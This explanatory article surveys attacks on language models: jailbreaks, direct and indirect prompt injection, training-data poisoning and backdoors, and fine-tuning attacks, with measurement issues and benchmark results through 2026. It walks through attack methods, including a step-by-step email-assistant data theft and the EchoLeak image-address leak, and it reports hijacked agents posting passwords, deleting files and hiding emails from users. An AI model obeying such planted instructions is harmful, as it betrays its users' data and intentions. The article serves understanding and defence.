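# Attacks that make language models act against their developers' intentions

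## What an attack on a language model is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, given the text so far, and repeats this step to write answers, summaries, program code or commands for other software. The companies that build these models want them to help with some requests, such as chemistry homework, and refuse others, such as a request for a nerve gas recipe. An attack on a language model is an attempt by an outsider to make it act against those intentions. Some attackers only type into a chat window. Others plant text where the model will read it, tamper with the data it learns from, or retrain their own copy of it.

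### How a chat model comes to have intended behaviour

A developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. This adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. There are often hundreds of billions of parameters. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how the model then generates text. The model computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process. After pretraining, the model has learned about chemistry, scams and good manners from the same text, but nothing in it marks which of these to use.

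Further training shapes how a language model answers. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the usual sequence using OpenAI's early InstructGPT model as an example. People write ideal answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Other people then compare alternative answers, and the developer uses their choices to build a second model, the reward model, which scores answers as those people would. Finally, the chat model generates answers, and the developer adjusts it to produce more of the kind that score well. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. It changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but leaves much of that knowledge in place, which is why NIST warns that attackers can target safety training to bring unwanted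 capabilities back.

Some developers publish how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's Model Spec, which gives OpenAI's rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the business that builds on the model, and then the user's. A few rules have no exceptions, but most of the others are defaults that a business or a user may change. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says the model should obey users and businesses except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer.

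Suppose Tarn, a fictional maker of electric kettles, puts an assistant on its website. It takes a developer's finished model, trains it a little more on its customer forum, and writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation. Tarn uses the prompt to tell the model to be brief, to discuss only kettles, and never to explain how to open the sealed base, where there is mains voltage. The model's intended behaviour is now set by both the developer and Tarn.

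Developers may also surround the model with classifiers, which are separate models that screen its inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built at the AI company Anthropic. One checks the whole input. The other estimates, at every token of the answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold. Account bans and monitoring are further safeguards, a term that also covers classifiers and safety training.

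### One stream of tokens

When a customer writes to Tarn's assistant, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and any web page or document the assistant has looked up into a single sequence of tokens. Labels show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that inside the model there is only a next token to predict, with no "data" or "instructions".

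Older technologies had the same problem. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the exchange. Engineers fixed this in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can properly fix this too, by sending the command and the user's text separately so that the database never executes the text. David C objects to the database comparison because it suggests that language models will get such a fix. Developers can train a model to give more weight to some parts of the sequence than others. An early version of OpenAI's rules, which the commentator Zvi quoted with approval in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required the model to treat commands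 inside quoted text and attachments as information. But the model learns this behavior in training, and it can fail on inputs unlike the training examples.

### Four kinds of attack

NIST lists four things an attacker may be able to do: query the model, control a resource that the model will read, control part of the training data, and change the model's parameters. Each ability corresponds roughly to one of the four main kinds of attack.

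| Attack | Who attacks | Access needed | Stage | Whose intentions it overrides | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Ordinary use of the model | While the model is in use | The developer's and the deploying business's | Mostly third parties, sometimes the user |
| Prompt injection | Someone who writes what the model will read | A web page, email, file or tool result | While the model is in use | The user's and the deploying business's | Often the user, or the business |
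| Data poisoning and backdoors | Someone who can slip material into the training data | Part of the training data | During training, with effects later | The developer's, and those of every business that builds on the model | Users, and people affected by the model's output |
| Fine-tuning attack | Someone who can train the model further | Downloaded weights, or a developer's retraining service | After the developer has finished | The developer's | Mostly third parties |

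A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a Tarn customer asks how to open the sealed base, and the assistant refuses. He then asks for a radio play scene in which an old repairman talks an apprentice through the job, and the assistant writes it, including the steps.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that the model reads for someone else. For example, a rival firm posts a review of a Tarn kettle and adds a line telling any AI system that summarises the page to recommend the firm's own product. When a customer who has no part in the attack asks Tarn's assistant what other buyers think, the assistant ends its summary by recommending the rival's product.

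Data poisoning means adding material to the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a prankster fills Tarn's customer forum with posts that recommend orange juice for removing limescale, Tarn trains on the forum, and the next version of the assistant repeats the tip to everybody. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. If the prankster's posts had paired the tip with an unusual phrase, the assistant might have given sound advice in all of Tarn's tests and recommended juice only to customers who used that phrase. Attackers usually create backdoors by poisoning data, but a supplier can also insert one directly into the parameters of a model it provides to others. NIST lists that method separately, as model poisoning.

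A fine-tuning attack is further training that removes or overrides a finished model's safety training. Tarn lets its dealers download the assistant's weights and run their own copies. One dealer, tired of refusals, trains his copy on sample conversations in which every question about the sealed base gets a full reply. The copy then answers such questions without having to be tricked. The assistant on Tarn's website is unchanged, but the dealer's copy no longer follows Tarn's rule, and Tarn has no way to restore the rule in that copy.

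The rows also differ in who can respond. A company that runs its own model can close a jailbreaker's account, but not that of a stranger who attacks the model through a web page. Once someone has the weights on their own machine, the company's classifiers and monitoring no longer apply.

### Attack success rate and universal jailbreaks

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which it obtains the forbidden behaviour. These two measures can give very different results from the same transcripts. Suppose a tester writes ten requests that Tarn's assistant should refuse and sends each one ten times, because the assistant picks its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. One request succeeds six times, four succeed once each, and five never succeed. The success rate per attempt is 10 per cent,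 because ten of the hundred attempts succeeded, but the rate per request is 50 per cent, because five of the ten requests succeeded at least once.

Researchers currently use both conventions. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, divides the number of successful attacks by the number attempted, and separately reports how many rounds of testing contained at least one success. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack several times and calculating a separate success rate for each, because an attacker with limited time cares how reliably a prompt works.

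Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate how quickly the gap between the two counts grows. If a request succeeds with probability p on one try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 0.98 probability of working at least once in 392 tries. The figure 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89 per cent success for their own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an established rival. Their method had drawn 392 answers per request and picked the most promising, while the rival had a single answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked an older open model, Llama 2 7B, 160 supposedly harmful questions with no jailbreak at all. With 50 answers per question and a higher randomness setting, 83 per cent of the questions succeeded at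 least once. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the study that supplied the questions had scored 88 per cent, under a somewhat different judging system. Some of the questions were also barely harmful, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

The measured success rate also depends on the judge, which in most studies is another program that makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a constructed example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each correctly. Because the judge more often misses successes with one model and more often counts failures as successes with the other, the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments, that a low rate can reflect a lack of ability more than safety, because the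 model may have failed to carry out a disguised request. A success rate is almost impossible to interpret without the number of tries, the list of requests and the judge. It also leaves out severity, which needs a separate rating.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues also require it to work reliably and draw out detailed, specific answers, so that the user in effect has a model without safeguards. They have in mind a novice attempting a long, technical task, such as making a chemical weapon, who needs help at many steps and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A lucky success on one question is of little use to this person. The success rate alone does not show whether a jailbreak is universal. If the five requests that got past Tarn's assistant had each needed a different trick, the success rate per request would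 still be 50 per cent, but nobody would have found a universal jailbreak.

### Neighbouring problems

Stealing a model or the data inside it is a different aim from making the model act against its developers' intentions. NIST's privacy category includes reconstructing a model's parameters from its answers, recovering passages of its training text, and establishing whether a given person's record was in the training set. An attacker who wants this information may not need the model to misbehave. The two aims overlap in practice, because someone who has obtained the parameters can then retrain the model, and because a prompt injection may be used to steal a user's private files.

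Models also misbehave without an attacker. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of its own written rules. Training can lag behind the rules or contradict them, and it can never cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also have produced the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then misbehave in a new situation. An assistant that recommends orange juice because it generalised badly from a recipe site has the same fault as one that a prankster poisoned, but the remedy is better training, because there is no attacker to catch or keep out.

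### How published taxonomies divide the field

The four-way division is one of several, and surveys can define the same term differently. NIST sorts attacks first by the attacker's goal, which may be to disrupt a service, make it produce wrong results, extract private information, or enable misuse. One technique can therefore appear under several headings. NIST also uses "prompt injection" more broadly than the table above does. It calls instructions that a user types to override the system prompt "direct" prompt injection, and would call the planted review "indirect".

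Xu and Parhi sort attacks by phase. They place jailbreaks and prompt injections in the phase when the model is in use, treat backdoors as a special type of poisoning, and put attacks that overload a service or defeat watermarks in a third group. They also class planting false text in a document collection that a model consults while answering as a training-phase attack, which is awkward because no training takes place. This attack belongs with prompt injection because it involves the same kind of access and happens at the same stage, even though the attacker plants a false statement rather than a command.

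Hong and colleagues, who reviewed 272 studies, use "jailbreak" for nearly every attack, including malicious fine-tuning and backdoors, which they class as jailbreaks that need access to the model's internals. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), writing about agents (models that act through tools such as a browser or email), use the term more narrowly. They separate how an attack enters from what it aims to do, and count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. Their survey would exclude the rival's planted review, which only alters a task the assistant was allowed to perform, but would include a review that made the assistant print instructions for opening the sealed base.

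In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) leave out training-phase attacks. From 932 papers, they built a grid of four targets by six kinds of defence that an attack might get around. Attacks that get past safety training made up 92 per cent of the distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 and 74 per cent in the first half of 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools grew from 5 to 16 per cent. A language model did the sorting, though human checkers agreed with 92 per cent of a sample of 200 of its classifications. Other schemes divide single categories more finely, such as the taxonomy of jailbreak techniques from the research organisation FAR.AI. The names of individual attacks are also unsettled, and Iyer and colleagues found one well-known method under 29 names.

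## Adversarial inputs and poisoned classifiers, 2013 to 2021

Researchers were attacking machine learning systems long before chatbots existed. Most of their targets were classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" or "stop sign". (The classifiers that screen a chat model's inputs and outputs are one special use.) *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) traces the field back to attacks on spam filters. An attacker could word a message so that the filter let it through, or feed the filter misleading training examples so that it blocked legitimate mail. Researchers later used both methods against neural networks.

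### Images with imperceptible changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. They called the altered picture an adversarial example. Given a picture x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier give x + r that label. Finding the exact smallest change is too hard, so they approximated it with an optimisation program that adjusts the pixels step by step. This worked on every picture they tried, with every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich".

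These changes lowered accuracy far more than random noise did. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

The examples also worked on networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the digit images into two halves and trained a separate network on each. They enlarged the changes in adversarial images made for one network to about 0.1 per pixel, then tested those images on the other. The error rate was 43 per cent in one direction and 27 per cent in the other, against under 3 per cent for random noise of the same size. An attacker could therefore build a substitute model, make adversarial examples for it, and try them on a system whose parameters he had never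 seen.

### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They suggested that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

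Suppose a linear classifier labels a 10,000-pixel picture "cat" if the weighted sum of its pixels is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a picture of a cat scores +1. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, so the picture now scores −1 and is labeled "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.02. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and no input changes by more than ε, the attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even if ε stays the same.

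A deep network has no single list of weights, but an attacker who has its parameters can compute something similar. The loss J measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient shows, for each pixel, whether more brightness would raise or lower that loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses only the direction:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the picture, θ the network's parameters, x the picture and y its correct label. The method changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse. This takes one gradient computation, whereas the earlier method needed a slow search for each picture. With ε at 0.25, one deep network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A person can see the change but can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues also made GoogLeNet,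 which classified ordinary photographs, give a wrong answer with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in brightness that a common image file can record.

The linear view also accounts for transfer. If networks trained on the same task learn roughly similar weights, a direction that causes errors in one will usually cause errors in another. The linear view was the generally accepted explanation by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), but it has not held up well as a description of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network is linear around each picture. A picture and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic of many small changes is still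 correct, and the fast method still works, but it is less clear why real networks are so easy to fool. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five attempts at an explanation from 2018 and 2019 alone.

### Adversarial training and its price

The main defence was to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted ordinary and altered pictures equally in training, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4 per cent.

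Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a general method, known as adversarial training. They wrote the goal as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example no more than a fixed amount per pixel, and L is the loss. The attacker picks the change δ that raises the loss on each picture the most, and the defender picks parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. The training program attacks each picture in several small steps, keeping the total change within S, and then updates the network on the result. When S was large and the program used only the one-step fast method, the network learned to handle examples made by that method but had no resistance to a multi-step attack.

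Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced a network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. Under the strongest attack they tried, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 45.8 per cent. Each update of the parameters required seven attack steps first, so it took roughly eight gradient computations instead of one. The method also required larger networks, because small ones put every picture in the same category. Accuracy under attack was much higher on handwritten digits, at 89.3 per cent, although it dropped sharply soon after the changes exceeded the size used in training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory" but concluded that robust networks might be within reach.

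Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the lost accuracy may be unavoidable in some tasks. They constructed a task with one strong clue, which is right 95 per cent of the time and which a small change cannot reverse, and a great many weak clues, which are almost useless alone but right more than 99 per cent of the time when averaged. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak clues because they give the best score, but an attacker can reverse their average by shifting each one slightly. They proved that any classifier with 99 per cent accuracy on this task gets at most 19 per cent right under attack, while one that uses only the strong clue gets 95 per cent right with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. The proof does not show whether photographs or sentences have the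 same structure, but the measured losses of accuracy are consistent with it.

Some later defences let developers choose how to balance robustness and accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's error under attack into its ordinary error and the extra error from inputs close to the border between categories, and designed a training method that balances the two. The method won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) notes that adversarial training, the simplest defence, seemed the most effective so far, and that later work had shown most other kinds to be ineffective.

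### Why text was harder to attack

Attacks on image classifiers were difficult to carry over to text because tokens are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter, but a language model's vocabulary is a fixed list with nothing between one entry and the next, so the gradient may point towards a useful change that corresponds to no token. People also notice a changed word more easily than a changed pixel, and a new word may alter what the sentence means, in which case a different answer is not a mistake. Adversarial training was difficult to carry over as well, because a defender has to specify the set of allowed changes, and language has no obvious equivalent of "a few levels of brightness per pixel".

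*HotFlip* (2017) got around the first problem by using the gradient to estimate which character replacement would do the most damage. It showed that a single replacement could make text classifiers fail. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea from single inputs to whole datasets. The researchers looked for a "universal trigger", a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same failure whatever text it was attached to.

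The search for a trigger begins by placing filler, such as "the" repeated several times, in front of a batch of texts. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The program computes how changing each trigger token's embedding would affect the loss for the attacker's chosen output, and uses this to score every token in the vocabulary as a replacement. The score is only a linear approximation, so the program runs the best candidates through the model, keeps those that work, and repeats the search on new batches. The attacker needs the model's parameters for the search, but anyone can copy and use the resulting trigger.

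Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. Adding a single word cut the accuracy of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another almost to zero on some categories. The single-word attack worked because the models had learned to rely on words that happened to go with one answer in their human-written training data.

The attack on GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, most closely resembles later attacks. Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that made racist text more likely, and found that about thirty racist sentences written by hand were enough as a target. The search produced a nonsensical string of six tokens for the smallest version of the model, which had 117 million parameters. They read 100 of its outputs and judged that 63 per cent contained an explicitly racist statement. On a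 version three times as large, the same string produced such statements 58 per cent of the time, in more fluent prose. The trigger included the name of a racial group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2 per cent of samples. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome refusals. In 2023, researchers first used this kind of search against chat models trained to refuse.

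### BadNets: a fault built in during training

Gu and colleagues instead attacked through the training data. Training a network was expensive, so many users paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a finished network and adapted it. *BadNets* examined what a dishonest supplier could do. Users would test the network on their own pictures and reject it if it did badly, so the fault could not show up in ordinary tests. Earlier work had shown that poisoned data could make a network misclassify a category, but a test set would have exposed that damage.

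The researchers copied some of the training pictures, added a small mark to each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and trained the network as usual. On handwritten digits, the mark was a bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner. In one version of the attack, they trained the network to classify every marked digit as the next one up. It did so more than 99 per cent of the time, and its error rate on clean digits was slightly lower than that of a network trained only on unaltered data.

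Gu and colleagues then built a detector for American traffic signs and used a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the mark. The detector classified over 90 per cent of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, and its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 per cent, against 90.0 for the unpoisoned version. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

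The backdoor partly survived when a user retrained the network for a new task. After retraining on clean Swedish signs, the network classified 74.9 per cent of unmarked signs correctly but only 61.6 per cent of marked ones. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 per cent after the same retraining. The effect was much weaker than in the original network, though Gu and colleagues could strengthen it with some loss of accuracy on unmarked signs. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial examples, because a backdoored network is doing what it was trained to do, which is to recognise a feature and respond to it. Other researchers later planted backdoors in language models.

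### Tay

Most of these attacks took place in laboratories, but Tay was a product open to the public. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot with the manner of a young American woman. On Tay's website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*). Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

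Users needed no technical skill to write "repeat after me" and have Tay repost whatever followed, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016). This resembles a jailbreak, since a user's message alone produced the forbidden output. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted such messages and then generated its own. If Tay was learning from its conversations, this was also data poisoning. It is unclear from the press accounts how much of each occurred. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and Lee admitted that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one.

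### What seemed to be at stake

An image classifier produces a label, so a successful attack produces a wrong label, and the danger lies in whatever relies on it. Mądry and colleagues gave self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as examples. Gu and colleagues considered a car that drives through a junction because of a sticker. Some of these harms could be fatal, but only if someone had put a classifier in charge of something dangerous.

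Systems that produced text seemed more likely to embarrass their owners. Wallace and colleagues worried about fake news articles that pass as genuine, home assistants that give vulgar answers, and who is responsible when a model produces something vile. They also mentioned a translation error that had led to a man's arrest, which shows that bad text could do real damage if somebody acted on it. But GPT-2 and Tay could not run commands or guide a novice through a difficult technical task, and anyone who got a racist paragraph out of GPT-2 could have written one without it.

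Some researchers also doubted whether the research addressed any real threats. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argued that anyone studying a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules would apply.

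## Prompt injection, from 2022 chatbots to today's agents

In 2022, a company could build a product on OpenAI's GPT-3 by writing an instruction, adding a customer's text underneath and sending both to the model. On 11 September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that the customer's text could easily override the company's instruction. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. The attack still worked after he added warnings that the text might contain tricks. On 12 September, the British programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The security firm Preamble claims to have discovered the flaw earlier. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt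 Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the firm's private report to 3 May.

Within days, Twitter users were doing the same to a working product. The Decoder described a GPT-3 bot that answered tweets about remote work. Without needing any programming knowledge, users got it to abandon its task and publish its own instructions. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), the first systematic study, called these results "goal hijacking", where the model does the attacker's task instead of its own, and "prompt leaking", where it reveals its instructions.

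The damage was small because the bot could leak only its instructions and could do nothing except tweet. Willison was still worried. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection", and that he wanted to be able to secure such software before releasing it.

### Attackers who never talk to the model

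Goodside and the Twitter users typed their instructions to the model themselves, which is known as direct injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) showed what an attacker could do by planting instructions in material that the model looks up for someone else. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits Greshake with the term "indirect prompt injection". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking.

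One of the Greshake demonstrations used Microsoft's Bing chat assistant, which could read the web page a user had open. The researchers hid text on a page, and the assistant then tried to coax personal details out of the user.

Indirect injection became more dangerous as developers gave models access to more data and let them take more actions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) lists browsing, planning trips, buying products, reading a user's data in other applications and acting on the user's behalf among these capabilities. An agent that obeys a hostile page can take unwanted actions, whereas a chatbot can only output the wrong text.

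### How an email assistant gives away private data

Suppose Tarn, the fictional kettle maker, gives its sales manager an AI assistant that can search her mailbox, read messages and send replies. A rival wants to know the prices Tarn charges its dealers.

1. The rival sends the manager what looks like an enquiry about a bulk order. Part of the message addresses the assistant. It asks for the dealer price list to go to an outside address, and for the summary to leave this out.
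2. The manager asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. She has never heard of the rival's message.
3. The assistant calls its mail-reading tool, and the software adds the messages to the same stream of tokens as the manager's request.
4. The model computes what should come next. Usually that is a summary. This time the planted text has made another tool call more likely, and the model writes a command to search the mailbox for the price list.
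5. The software runs the command because it comes from the assistant, which has permission to search. The price list joins the stream, and the model writes a second command that sends it to the rival.
6. The assistant gives the manager a correct summary of her other mail.

Every command came from a program that was authorized to give it, and no one stole a password or broke into a server. In 2025 Willison called the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. If the assistant cannot search old mail, it has no price list to send. If it reads only messages from colleagues, the rival cannot reach it unless he takes over a colleague's account. If it cannot send anything outside Tarn, it cannot send him the price list.

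Stolen data can leave by a route that is hard to spot, as in EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker emails an employee, and the message sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieves the message as background. Instructions planted in the message make Copilot include an image address in its answer, with private data written into the address. Loading the image delivers the data to the attacker, without Copilot sending an email or the employee clicking on anything. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) therefore cites EchoLeak as a leak without user interaction. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published it and said it knew of no affected customers.

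The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent that lacks one of the three elements can still do harm. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data leaves the mailbox.

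### Measuring how often it works

The first widely used test for agents was *AgentDojo* (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a workplace chat service, with 97 ordinary tasks such as paying a bill. The researchers planted hostile instructions in the emails and files that an agent reads during these tasks, which produced 629 combinations of a task and an attack. Code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks matter equally, because an agent that ignored all its email would be safe from attacks sent that way but would be useless to its user. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in under a quarter of cases, and a separate attack detector reduced this to 8 per cent.

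AgentDojo's attacks were mostly fixed templates, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. Gray Swan, a security company founded by two Carnegie Mellon University professors, therefore began paying the public to attack agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues describe its 2025 competition, in which participants sent 1.8 million injection attacks to 22 agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3 per cent, made agents break their rules on matters such as access to data. According to Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security*, every agent failed, and between 15 and 50 per cent of the attacks also worked on other models. Some agents posted passwords on social media or erased a user's home directory.

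Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition only on indirect injection, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government institutes. They built 41 scenarios for agents that call tools, agents that write code, and agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as a product review or a comment in a code file. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Program code generally checked the action, and another model judged the answer.

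The secrecy condition makes the test more realistic, since most users read only the final answer. Mia and colleagues found a similar gap in their experiments on agents. A filter could make the last message safe while the planning and tool use behind it remained unsafe.

In about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 464 people succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent of attempts) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent). At least one attack succeeded in every scenario for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent) for Opus 4.5. The success rate stayed roughly constant as the number of attempts grew, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

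Attacks that beat strong models often beat weak ones too. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks, which told the model it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think attacks like these exploit something that all the models learn when developers train them to follow instructions. Which company made a model mattered more than how capable it was, though confirming this would require testing a wider range of models.

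The test that produced these rates was generous to attackers. Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a stranger sending an email would have to guess. But they had only one message. The organisers had also switched off the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for one-message attacks and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

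### The models of 2026

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 depends heavily on the test. In the competition, 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, but many of those attempts were poor ones by beginners. When Dziemian and colleagues sent it 2,679 attacks that had already beaten some model, 2.5 per cent succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that "very strong" attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred.

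If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be more than 99 per cent. The real figure is far lower, which suggests that attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. A business can't tell from an average whether its own product is easy or hard to attack.

Results improved a good deal in 2026. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that 0.2 per cent of single attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. In December Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results covering many developers. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, and includes a second version of the company's indirect injection test. iAfrica's *New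 Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of the injection scores.

| Model | Source of the figure | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | The Space Lab | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The Space Lab | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The Space Lab | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The Space Lab | 5.9% |
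| GPT-5.6 Sol | The Space Lab | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tracker, via iAfrica | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Tracker, via iAfrica | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tracker, via Fakti.bg | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Tracker, via iAfrica | 94.3% |

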